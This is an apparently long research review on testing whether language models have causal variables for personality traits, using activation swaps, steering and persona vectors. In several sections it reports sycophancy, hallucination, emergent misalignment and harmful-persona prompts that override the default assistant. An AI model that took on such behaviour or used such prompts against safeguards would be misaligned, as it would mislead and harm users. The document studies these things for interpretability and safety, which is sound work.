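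*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves which kinds of flexibility are harmless, assuming that the coordinates are already divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. Any invertible function within a block, linear or not, preserves every constructive abstraction based on those blocks. So does reordering the coordinates, as long as one keeps track of which block each belongs to. Every other invertible function breaks at least one such abstraction. So if researchers have the right caution subspace, it doesn't matter how caution is arranged inside it, because they swap the whole subspace. But the theorem assumes they have already found that subspace, which is the difficult part.

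### Several algorithms with a perfect score

Rival explanations are also a reason to doubt a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a score picks out a single explanation, a property they call *identifiability*. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively and matched variables to sets of neurons without rotating the activations.

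One of Méloux and colleagues' networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first". Méloux and colleagues count 56 algorithms that a network of this depth could implement. They tested only two of them on this network and found 159 different ways to match variables to neurons with an IIA of one, including several for each algorithm.

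Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained to compute various logic gates. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. The median number of matches rose from 8 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five. The median fell as the number of gates a network had to compute at once increased to four, and did not change significantly beyond that. They had expected a fall, because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently.

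Two binary inputs give only four basic cases, so each hypothesis can be tested with only a few distinct swaps. A hypothesis about a language model can be tested with far more. The results therefore don't show that a trait hypothesis in a language model has thousands of perfect rivals. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

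They also consider whether uniqueness matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any algorithm that works. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. For traits, uniqueness matters because rival variables can lead to different expectations about untested situations.

### Agreeableness or an expectation of approval

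Suppose a user shows an assistant a flawed essay. An assistant described as accommodating praises it, and one described as blunt criticizes it. Researchers find a subspace that passes every swap and call it agreeableness. But the network may instead compute whether praise will win the user's approval. The computed answer might be yes only for the accommodating assistant, if the network infers that people don't go to a blunt one for praise. If every user in the test wants encouragement, the two variables have the same value on every input. They then predict the same result for every swap, so both get a perfect score.

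Researchers can separate them by varying what the user wants. Suppose the unmodified network then behaves as follows:

| Assistant | User wants | Agreeable? | Expects approval for praise? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | Encouragement | Yes | Yes | Praise |
| Accommodating | Criticism | Yes | No | Criticize |
| Blunt | Encouragement | No | No | Criticize |
| Blunt | Criticism | No | No | Criticize |

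Both hypotheses still fit all four answers. In the agreeableness model, the network stores the assistant's character and later combines it with the user's wish. In the approval model, it combines them first and stores the resulting expectation.

In the decisive pair, the base run has a blunt assistant and a user who wants encouragement, while the source run has an accommodating assistant and a user who wants criticism. The assistant criticizes the essay in both runs. Copying agreeableness from the source into the base makes the assistant accommodating while the user still wants encouragement, so the answer should change to praise. Copying the expectation of approval should change nothing, because it is "no" in both runs.

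A second pair reverses the predictions. Both assistants are accommodating, but the user wants criticism in the base and encouragement in the source. Copying agreeableness should change nothing, while copying the expectation should produce praise. With both pairs, neither hypothesis can pass just because a swap had no effect.

The two hypotheses disagree on only 4 of the 16 ordered pairs of these inputs. A swap that copied the expectation would therefore still score 75% as a test of agreeableness, so researchers should report results on those 4 pairs separately. They also need to vary which letter marks praise, as in the caution example. The swap should come after both the description and the user's wish, because the network can't form the expectation until it has read both. Both hypotheses may be right in different layers, if the network first computes agreeableness and then uses it to form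 the expectation.

The expectation of approval is hard to distinguish from a decision to praise, because the two variables have matching values on each of the four inputs. Researchers could add a question about how the user would react to praise, since the answer should be affected by copying an expectation but not by copying a decision. Each test of this kind rules out only a rival that somebody has already thought of.

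### Which mappings can support an explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction against the theorem about arbitrary mappings and connect the theorem to an old dispute in philosophy. Putnam and Searle argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping links their states, implementation becomes trivial. Other philosophers hoped that causal requirements would solve this problem, but the theorem shows that a network can meet those requirements too if the mapping is unrestricted.

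For Geiger and colleagues, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings between the two are permitted. If every mapping is permitted, they accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They don't find this absurd, because someone could in principle use the mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also help predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

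Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. If the child has learned a general procedure for comparing pairs, it should also work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness did so at most within a limited domain. Likewise, a subspace for agreeableness learned from essays should work when a user presents a business plan. There is no reason to expect this if the mapping only stores the predictions for essays.

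Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the mappings that the theorem guarantees. This is true of one hypothesis in the equality task, that the network stores the identity of the first object, for which accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping. But in the name task, the mapping reached 100% accuracy in random models. The mapping's failure with new names supports Geiger and colleagues' position better than any difficulty in training does.

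They argue for linear mappings because later parts of a network can easily read information that is available in linear form. They know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly, so other networks might too. Some structures that look non-linear are less of a problem. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, but a linear method can swap the two-dimensional subspace that contains the circle.

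Predicting new cases is the more useful standard for a trait test. People who call a model agreeable expect it to be agreeable in situations they haven't seen, so testing on new cases only checks what their claim implies. Linear mappings are a sensible default because they leave less room for memorized answers, but *Parasite Features* shows that they still need to be tested on new cases.

### Evidence without a mapping, and stated assumptions

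Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, avoid mappings. They consider linear DAS both too flexible, because it finds structure in untrained models, and too limited, because it can't find non-linear structure. They instead fine-tune a model on a single example and measure which other examples the change affects. In one experiment, they trained a model to replace a word like "taller" with "tall" in one sentence. The change spread mainly to other comparatives and much less to words like "teacher", where "-er" has a different function. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of the two functions, RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 with its trained weights and 0.52 with random weights.

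Researchers could similarly train a model on one bold decision about a folder and check whether it also becomes bolder with payments and forecasts. The result would be useful independent evidence because no mapping could have produced it. But it would show how learning spreads between behaviors, not whether they depend on one quantity during a run. Because fine-tuning can shift many traits at once, the experiment would also need a control example unrelated to caution.

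All these methods rest on assumptions, and in *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state them openly, as economists do when they make causal claims. In the abstract, researchers should state whether they make a causal claim and which strategy supports it. They should then list each assumption, what would test it or count against it, and how the conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu point out that a high IIA in DAS does not show whether the search found a genuine alignment or a spurious one.

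They examined ten interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same for a sample of 30, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details of those papers, where such a section would hardly be visible. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how common the omission is. The proposal is still worth adopting for traits, where a statement could look like this:

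| Assumption | Test | Conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The trait occupies a linear subspace | Compare a rotation with a small non-linear mapping on new descriptions and situations | The linear score understates how well the hypothesis fits |
| The search finds structure that training created | Repeat the search on an untrained copy | Part of the score comes from the search |
| The subspace holds the trait and not a known rival | Use pairs on which the two predict different answers | The evidence supports the rival as much as the trait, or more |
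| The tested situations represent the ones in the claim | Leave whole kinds of situation out of training | The claim applies only to the kinds that passed |

Researchers should write the statement before they run the search. Otherwise they can drop a rival once its predictions turn out to be right, or redefine the trait to cover only the situations where the swap worked.

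## What experiments on trait representations have tested so far

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested a personality trait by swapping activations and comparing the results with a high-level model. Researchers have used distributed alignment search (DAS) to study grammar, pronouns, metaphors and arithmetic, but they have mostly used steering to study personality. The steering experiments still bear on the trait hypothesis, which combines four claims: some internal quantity varies with the trait, changing that quantity affects behavior in many situations, the model's ordinary behavior depends on it, and the quantity can change while other traits stay the same. There is good evidence for the first two claims and much less for the other two.

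### Traits as directions

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a direction for a trait. A program takes the trait's name and a short definition and writes prompts that elicit opposite behaviors, such as sycophantic and straightforward replies. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations during the two kinds of reply. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and used two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

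Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter users, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent facts. The experiments also used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The activation along the vector, measured before the reply began, predicted how the model would behave. But the system prompts asked for the trait more or less openly, so the activation could reflect that request rather than the trait.

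In an experiment with training data, Anthropic used trait vectors to sort a large set of real conversations. Models fine-tuned on the conversations with the strongest sycophancy signal became more sycophantic than models fine-tuned on a random sample. This held even after a language model had filtered out the openly sycophantic conversations, so the vector evidently responds to more than explicit flattery. However, the experiment tests what a model learns from a conversation, which may not be what drives its answer in a single run.

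Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map the 275 roles and 240 traits mentioned earlier. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A second model judged whether each reply fitted the role, and the role's vector was the average of the activations over the replies that did. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. They defined the *Assistant Axis* as the default assistant's average activation vector minus the average of the role vectors.

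Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to adopt another persona. When a prompt told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it normally said it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the assistant made models less likely to go along with prompts that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time.

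The direction also affected base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Steering two of them toward the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The default character may therefore use the same representations as the human roles a model can play, which gives some reason to expect swaps between induced personas and the default to work.

One of their interventions, *activation capping*, comes closer to using natural values. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ a threshold, capping changes the activation vector h to

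h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

With τ = 2, capping raises a value of −1 along the axis to 2 and leaves a value of 5 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded in ordinary and role-playing replies, so the new value is one that the model also produces without intervention. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. A swap would go further, because researchers would take the new value from a particular source run and predict a particular answer.

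The axis measures closeness to the default character, though, which is broader than any one trait. A model's position on it after one turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with harmful answers in the next turn, which corresponds to 15 to 27% of the variation. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. These results support a general variable, like the rival "behave well" variable, more than a variable for caution.

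### One feature per trait in new situations

*From Representations to Behaviors* tests more directly whether one internal quantity affects a model's behavior in many situations. It studies an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents each activation vector as a long list of feature values, most of which are zero at any given token.

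For each of the Big Five traits, the researchers had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair begin with the same situation and end with opposite reactions. In one pair about a karaoke night, the extraverted person picks upbeat songs and gets others to join in, while the introverted one watches and sings a few songs at leisure. A feature became a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more sentences of one kind than of the other, and in at least 20% of the sentences of one kind.

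The researchers then steered with each candidate at several strengths on six open questions. A candidate qualified if the replies changed coherently in line with the trait on at least one question, which is a lenient standard for a variable that should affect behavior broadly. In a separate check of 723 candidates, a panel of psychologists accepted 138, an average of about 28 per trait. The language model that did the first round of judging accepted 286, but the psychologists accepted only 103 of those, so the main procedure needed its human audit. Many features can evidently shift the same trait, although the study follows only one per trait.

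The selected features respond to more than particular words. After the researchers had the sentences rewritten with different vocabulary and syntax, the extraversion feature was active in 446 extraverted sentences and 148 introverted ones, compared with 429 and 110 before. Full stops account for 86% of the conscientiousness feature's strongest activations, but the feature can't simply detect punctuation, because it was active in 347 conscientious sentences and only 31 of their counterparts. It may summarize the clause that has just ended, as the researchers suggest.

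The main test used a separate set of situations in which a user asks for advice and the model chooses among options. The score is the share of valid answers that express the high end of the trait. The table also includes results for a persona prompt, which show how much a description alone changes the same model's score.

| Trait | No intervention | Feature added | Feature subtracted | Prompt for high trait | Prompt for low trait |
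|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | 0.785 | 0.628 | 0.758 | 0.610 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | 0.904 | 0.829 | 0.861 | 0.822 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.397 | 0.572 | 0.215 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.102 | 0.221 | 0.126 |
| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.516 | 0.616 | 0.403 |

The scores for all five traits moved in the expected order, but a feature with no effect would produce that order by chance one time in six, and openness hardly moved. The prompt shifted openness much further, so the model can express the trait, but the chosen feature carries little of it. For extraversion, adding the feature raised the score by 0.215, 1.7 times as much as the prompt did, while subtracting it lowered the score only about a fifth as much as the introversion prompt did. If the feature were a variable that the prompt sets and the model's choices depend on, its effects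 relative to the prompts should not differ so much between the two directions.

The size of the intervention may be part of the reason. The researchers added the largest activation the feature had reached in the autoencoder's training data, which is more than most extraverted sentences would produce. They had no control with randomly chosen features, but they did compare the features with vectors made from average differences. These vectors shifted agreeableness and openness further than the features did, and at least 94% of the answers stayed valid. For extraversion and conscientiousness, adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered the score. For neuroticism, adding it raised the score to 0.929, but only 14% of the answers were still valid.

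Finally, the researchers applied the same features to a benchmark of social skills. Adding the extraversion feature raised accuracy on expressive skill from 0.447 to 0.521 and lowered it on goal regulation from 0.389 to 0.289. They interpret such patterns as the costs and benefits that psychologists associate with each trait in people. This is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because they report selected abilities and match them to the literature afterwards. Some of the tests are also very small. The scores for artistic skill (0.462, 0.615 and 0.769) fit 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13. Four rows, including energy regulation and persuasive skill, are identical in the results for extraversion and neuroticism. These rows are probably a mistake, since two features in different layers are unlikely to give eight matching scores.

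Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) had already reported similar effects in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, but the two studies share a steering method and lead authors, so they don't independently confirm each other. The best-supported conclusion is that single features can shift extraversion and neuroticism in situations that weren't used to find those features.

### When words and choices disagree

A judge who reads a model's reply may score the model's description of itself and miss its behavior. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) separates the two by having Qwen 2.5-7B play economic games, in which a choice is often an amount of money. Sun and Zhang measured how altruistic another model judged each reply to be, how far the activations lay along an altruism vector, and what Qwen chose.

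The vector came from replies to 50 moral dilemmas, each presented with five prefixes that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. In the games, altruistic prefixes raised both the ratings and the activation along the vector, but selfish prefixes produced much the same results as no prefix. The model may be selfish by default, or selfishness may lie along a different direction.

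Steering produced large changes in behavior. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give away. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered toward altruism. Weak steering toward selfishness made it slightly more selfish, but stronger steering increased its offers again. If a single quantity ran from selfish to altruistic, lowering it should not make the model more generous. At that strength, however, the activations may be so unnatural that the result is weak evidence about the trait.

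In the apology game, where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half. Adding a forgiveness vector made the replies sound more forgiving in every game, but it made the choices less forgiving in three kinds of game. In one of these, where the model decides how much money to entrust to a player who has betrayed it, its reply discussed rebuilding confidence at length, but it sent a cautious sum of around $30.

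A high-level model in which forgiveness raises the amount sent would make the wrong prediction about this vector, even though a judge's ratings alone would suggest that the vector controls forgiveness. The vector may represent a way of talking about forgiveness, or a cautious approach to repairing trust that people would also call forgiving. Either way, the hypothesis has to specify a choice as well as a tone, and researchers should score the choice.

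Sun and Zhang also made vectors for what the model expects of other players. These vectors changed its predictions about the other player more than the altruism vector did, and more consistently in the intended direction. So the model seems to represent its own altruism and other players' altruism in partly different ways. This is relevant to the earlier question about Maria, because a variable for the caution of whichever character is under discussion would not produce such a difference.

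### Removing a direction

To test whether ordinary behavior depends on a direction, removing it is better than steering with it. *The Steerable Self* found that adding vectors for the Big Five traits in small Llama models raised judges' trait scores by about 25% at the best layer, while removing the corresponding directions had no reliable effect. This would be expected if the models expressed these traits in several ways, or if steering along these directions changed behavior that doesn't ordinarily depend on them.

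Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports stronger evidence from removal experiments. *Emergent misalignment* is a broad change of character after narrow fine-tuning. For example, models trained to write insecure code or give bad medical advice may start to praise dictators in unrelated conversations. Nadaf looked for a subspace that exists before such fine-tuning and explains why the change is so broad.

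Nadaf's method for finding the subspace is unusually close to the caution example. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations over its tokens had to come from the description. Nadaf did this separately in four areas, including code and sports, and kept four directions for each. The average overlap between areas was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical).

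High overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared trait, because the descriptions are similar in every area. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped even more, at 0.80. But the persona and style subspaces overlapped little with each other (0.18), so the reckless character isn't just a writing style.

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to a broad set of questions from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised misalignment step by step from 0% to 45.4%, with nearly all answers still coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

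These controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would prevent misalignment. They are an imperfect match, because the persona subspace probably carries more of the model's activity than a random one. The removal also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so the model may have lost the ability to learn any bad character. The subspace partly overlaps with the Assistant Axis (cosine 0.57), but Nadaf repeated the removal without the overlapping part and again found no misalignment, so the Assistant Axis doesn't explain the result.

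The result most relevant to a trait variable is a smaller effect, which Nadaf found by removing the subspace only while an already fine-tuned model was answering. This eliminated 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17 to 52%), while removing a random subspace made no difference. So this model's misbehavior depends partly on the subspace, and the rest may arise in other ways. This is the best evidence so far that a model's conduct without a persona prompt depends on something like a trait variable, though it comes from one model, and the experiment set the component to zero instead of giving it the value from a cautious run. The experiment also measured misconduct in general, so the subspace could represent bad character instead of recklessness. Adding the subspace component while the model answers the earlier soccer question, where the bold choice is better, would help distinguish the two.

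Nadaf also cites research on persona vectors in which the researchers penalized changes along a trait's direction during fine-tuning, and the model acquired the trait along other directions. A direction can therefore cause a trait in one version of a model but account for little of it in the next.

### Changing one trait without the others

If caution and warmth are separate variables, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (*Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, 2026) examined this for Big Five steering vectors in Llama 3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and found that the vectors depended substantially on one another.

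If the directions for two traits are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), adding 1 along the first also adds 0.6 along the second, so steering one trait partly steers the other. Removing the shared part from the second direction and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first. Bhandari and colleagues compared the original vectors with partly and fully perpendicular versions. They conclude that the traits occupy a slightly coupled subspace, which limits independent control. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, summarize the finding as showing that geometric independence doesn't guarantee independent effects on behavior. Later layers can combine two perpendicular directions, and the same behavior can count toward two traits, as when a talkative reply also seems friendly.

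How much interference matters in practice seems to vary. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model with a vector for nervousness, which had a correlation of 0.60 with the vector for carelessness. The nervousness score rose by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4, or 18% as much. The researchers call this highly targeted, which may be fair for a steering tool, but an interchange test would have to count every careless answer the swap caused as an error. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply adding several trait vectors at once fails because they interfere destructively, and proposes a sequential method that makes them perpendicular.

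Zai and colleagues scored more than 2,100 fictional characters on eight tendencies from Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic. They found a joint direction for a pair of tendencies by comparing the ten characters with the highest combined scores to the ten with the lowest. If each tendency had its own direction, the joint direction should be roughly a weighted sum of the two. For twelve combinations, the matching pair of directions explained the joint direction better than unrelated pairs did, but left a substantial part unexplained. Some of that part may be noise, since ten characters can share many traits by chance.

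None of this shows that the traits lack separate variables. A vector made from average differences includes everything that distinguishes the two groups of texts. If the conscientious characters in the data are also polite, their vector will contain politeness even if the network represents the two traits separately. Multi-task DAS is designed to separate such attributes, but nobody appears to have tried it on personality traits.

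### Swaps between persona runs

A few experiments transfer natural activations between runs with different personas. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) gave a model either a favorable or an unfavorable role and asked whether a document was relevant to a query. It then copied activations from the favorable run into the unfavorable one and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer recovered. Poonia and Jain similarly measured how personas affect right and wrong answers, using ten pairs of personas. Both show that natural activations can carry the effect of a role. But both measure competence at a task, and the expected answer is always the one from the source run, so an intervention that only copied that answer would also pass the test.

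*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* swaps activations in both directions between a hallucinating and a correct run of the same prompt, with controls that use activations from elsewhere. Hallucination is one of the traits Anthropic made persona vectors for. However, a difference between two runs of the same prompt concerns whether that particular answer goes wrong, while a disposition to make things up would have to show in other prompts too.

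The experiments that come closest to testing personality replaced a nurse's cached keys and values with those of an anxious bootcamp graduate. The effect grew with the proportion mixed in. Using 25% of the graduate's values in the middle layers produced 0.6 of the graduate's typical phrases per 100 words, 50% produced 3.2, and full replacement produced 15.5. Damaged text can also score high on this count, so a convincing test would, according to *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, need at least two behaviors that share no wording or format and that change together under the intervention. A trait variable should produce essentially this pattern. The researchers tried to design suitable material with a more fluent character, but the character could still be identified from simple features such as length, and they stopped before collecting ratings.

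### An interchange test from matched pairs

The material in *From Representations to Behaviors* could meet that standard with modest changes. Each prompt would present a new situation with two options, A and B, followed by one sentence from a matched pair as an example of how the assistant behaves. The high-level model would be the same as in the caution example, with extraversion in place of caution.

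Suppose the base question is how to spend a free Saturday, with a street party as A and a book at home as B. The introverted karaoke sentence follows, so the answer is B. The source question is how to celebrate a promotion, with a quiet dinner as A and a big party as B. An extraverted sentence about a different situation follows, so the answer is again B. Copying extraversion from the source into the base should change the base answer to A, the street party, although the answer was B in both original runs.

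Researchers could first swap just the extraversion feature that the study has already identified. If the feature is 0.3 in the base, 2.1 in the source and 12 at its recorded maximum, the swap adds 1.8 times the feature's direction, whereas the published intervention would add 12 times that direction. Because the feature is fixed in advance, nothing in this test is fitted to the predicted answers. The feature responds strongly to words such as "energy" and "lively", so the swap should cover the whole sentence, with base and source sentences of equal length, and some source sentences should express extraversion without these words.

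If this fails, the trait may still have a variable that one feature doesn't capture, and researchers could use DAS to search for a direction. A random split of the 500 pairs would be a poor test, since they come from only about 33 kinds of situation and the same kinds would appear in both training and test sets. The pairs also cover six aspects of extraversion, with about 83 pairs for each, so researchers could train on warmth, sociability, activity and cheerfulness, then test on assertiveness and excitement seeking. The search may not succeed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search for the carried digit in addition in two versions of a model, and the best swaps gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems.

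Experiments have shown that strongly steering one feature makes a model choose extraverted options more often. Swaps of natural size would give a new result if they produced the predicted letter for aspects of extraversion that the search had never used, including when neither run had given that letter. A swap should not change the answer if the source is equally extraverted or if the question is about agreeableness. If natural swaps had no effect while full-strength steering still worked, the rise from 0.446 to 0.661 would mostly reflect the strength of the steering.

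## What a failed test would show

If natural swaps of a candidate trait variable don't change a model's choices, it is tempting to conclude that the model lacks the trait. But the prediction rests on several assumptions at once. In the caution example, these are:

1. The network computes a degree of caution, and its answers depend on it as the high-level model specifies.
2. The descriptions in the prompts actually give it different values.
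3. It is present at the layer and position of the swap, and later layers don't recompute it from the text.
4. A rotation can separate it from everything else there.
5. The search had enough examples and training to find that rotation.

A failed swap shows only that at least one of these is false, and only the first is about the trait.

A failure should lower confidence in the trait variable more if the search was likely to find it, assuming it exists. Suppose researchers think beforehand that the variable has a 50% chance of existing, and that the search never succeeds when there is no such variable. If the search finds existing variables 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 44%. If it finds them 90% of the time, a failure lowers it to 9%.

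*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) investigates whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on whatever caused the answer. Under the paper's rule, a negative result supports only the verdict "not established", and only for the intervention, place, output measure and strength tested. This is a sensible default, but it is too cautious when researchers have good reason to think their search would have found the variable if it existed.

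Some failures also come from the scoring, since a match count misses any effect too small to change the answer. For the same reason, Eftekharizadeh doesn't accept identical text as proof that an intervention had no effect.

### Reading the pattern of failures

The pairs on which swaps fail often suggest which assumption is wrong.

| Result | Likeliest reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No swap has any effect | The swap misses the place that matters, or the network recomputes the trait from the description | Patch the whole state at every position from the description onward, then try the search on a planted variable |
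| Swaps work within a situation but not across situations | The network has separate habits or several narrower traits | Find out which situations allow swaps with one another, and repeat the search in later layers |
| Swaps work with only one persona wording | The subspace holds traces of the words | Train on more varied descriptions and search later layers |
| Swaps work between prompted personas but not with the default character | The variable matters only in role-play | Try cautious characters unlike the assistant as sources, then a fine-tuned copy |
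| Whole-state patching works, but no small subspace does | The trait occupies many directions or has a non-linear form, or the patch copies the answer letter | Look at pairs with different layouts, then allow more directions |
| The target trait changes, but so do others | The network has one broader variable, or the subspace is too large | Penalize side effects in training and test on traits left out of it |
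| Swaps make bold runs cautious but not cautious runs bold | Several parts of the network can each produce caution | Swap several places at once |

The last pattern would arise if, for example, the network acted cautiously whenever at least one of three places held a cautious value. Copying a cautious value into one of these places would make a bold run cautious, but copying a bold value into one place of a cautious run would change nothing, because the other two would still hold cautious values. Accuracy on trait-differing pairs would then be 50%, the same as for two narrower traits, but scoring the two directions separately would distinguish these cases.

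The same pattern can have a more ordinary cause. If the log odds of the cautious answer are +6 in cautious runs and −1 in bold ones, a swap that shifts them by 2 in either direction will change the answer only in the bold runs. Comparing log odds instead of answers would show that the swap affects both.

Each further check needs situations and descriptions that the researchers haven't used yet, because if they kept testing new methods on the same data after each failure, one would eventually pass by luck. Eftekharizadeh fixes every method in advance and runs it once on the test data.

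### Several kinds of sycophancy

If swaps work in some situations but not others, one trait word may cover several variables. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) present evidence of this for sycophancy in *Gotta Catch them all*. They gave 948 situations with social pressure to Gemma 2 9B and used system prompts to make it agree with users either out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict.

The replies were hard to tell apart. A judge model that saw only the text and chose among five labels was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognized 72% of the approval-seeking replies, 49% of the warm ones and only 19% of the conflict-avoiding ones. A linear classifier applied to the network's activations separated the three kinds perfectly from layer 14 onward.

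The perfect separation could come from traces of wording alone, because each kind of agreement had its own system prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore also used prompts without a persona, in which only the situation invited one kind of agreement. A classifier trained on these prompts was right 96.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on one sort of prompt and tested on the other were less accurate, reaching 81.7% after the researchers removed a constant offset. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may still reflect regularities in the text of the situations.

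A high-level model with one sycophancy variable would assign all three kinds the same value. It might pass many swaps anyway, since Jain and colleagues found that the three share a dominant direction. It would be more likely to fail where the reasons for agreeing lead to different behavior. Suppose a user makes a false claim and adds that they admire people who correct them. An assistant that wants approval should correct the claim, while one that avoids conflict may still give in. If swaps from the two kinds of source had these different effects, researchers should replace the single variable with two or three rather than give up on internal causes altogether.

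Jain and colleagues also report that adding eight directions to neutral runs reproduced 98% of the behavioral shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs had an effect of less than 7%. They conclude that the network represents each kind of sycophancy redundantly, which would fit the last row of the table.

However, the two percentages measure different things. For removal, 100% is the effect of setting the whole activation vector at that layer to zero, which would ruin almost any output, so a model could lose all its sycophancy and still score low. The researchers also removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could recover the information from earlier tokens. Swaps between sycophantic and neutral runs, scored by whether the model agrees with the user, would be a fairer test of redundancy.

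### Directions that change with the conversation or the language

A subspace can also fail the test because the network uses it differently in another context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness or teach about the spiritual power of chakras.

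By the end of the conversation, the direction had reversed for questions about its topic, so false answers lay on the "factual" side. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they had been. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing.

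In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the model along a direction measured just before it answered. This made "yes" more likely in an empty context and after the conversation about consciousness, but it made "no" more likely after the conversation about chakras. They caution that this direction comes from a different position than the ones in their main results, so the steering doesn't test whether those directions cause anything.

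A reversal of this kind could cause the test to miss a working trait variable. Suppose that +1 along some direction means "cautious" and −1 means "bold" at the start of a conversation, and that these meanings are reversed ten turns later. Swaps between two early runs or two late runs succeed because source and base use the same code, but every swap between an early and a late run fails. If half of the pairs mix early and late runs, the accuracy is 50%, the same as for a swap that does nothing. Sorting the pairs by turn would show 100% accuracy for the unmixed pairs and 0% for the mixed ones.

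Researchers might instead have mislabeled the variable. If the direction represents what the current character would affirm, its meaning never changed, and the high-level model needs a variable for the character's view rather than one for factuality.

Languages raise a similar problem. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains only a small part of the gap between Swahili and English. Poor translations may explain some of the rest, because a language model translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations.

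Suppose the English and Swahili caution directions also had a cosine similarity of 0.378. If cautious and bold runs in Swahili differed only along the Swahili direction, and the output responded only to that direction, a swap along the English direction would have 0.378², or 14%, of the full effect. For Spanish, it would have 83%. An English subspace could therefore fail in Swahili even if the network computes caution in both languages. Learning a second subspace from Swahili prompts would show whether the network does compute caution in both.

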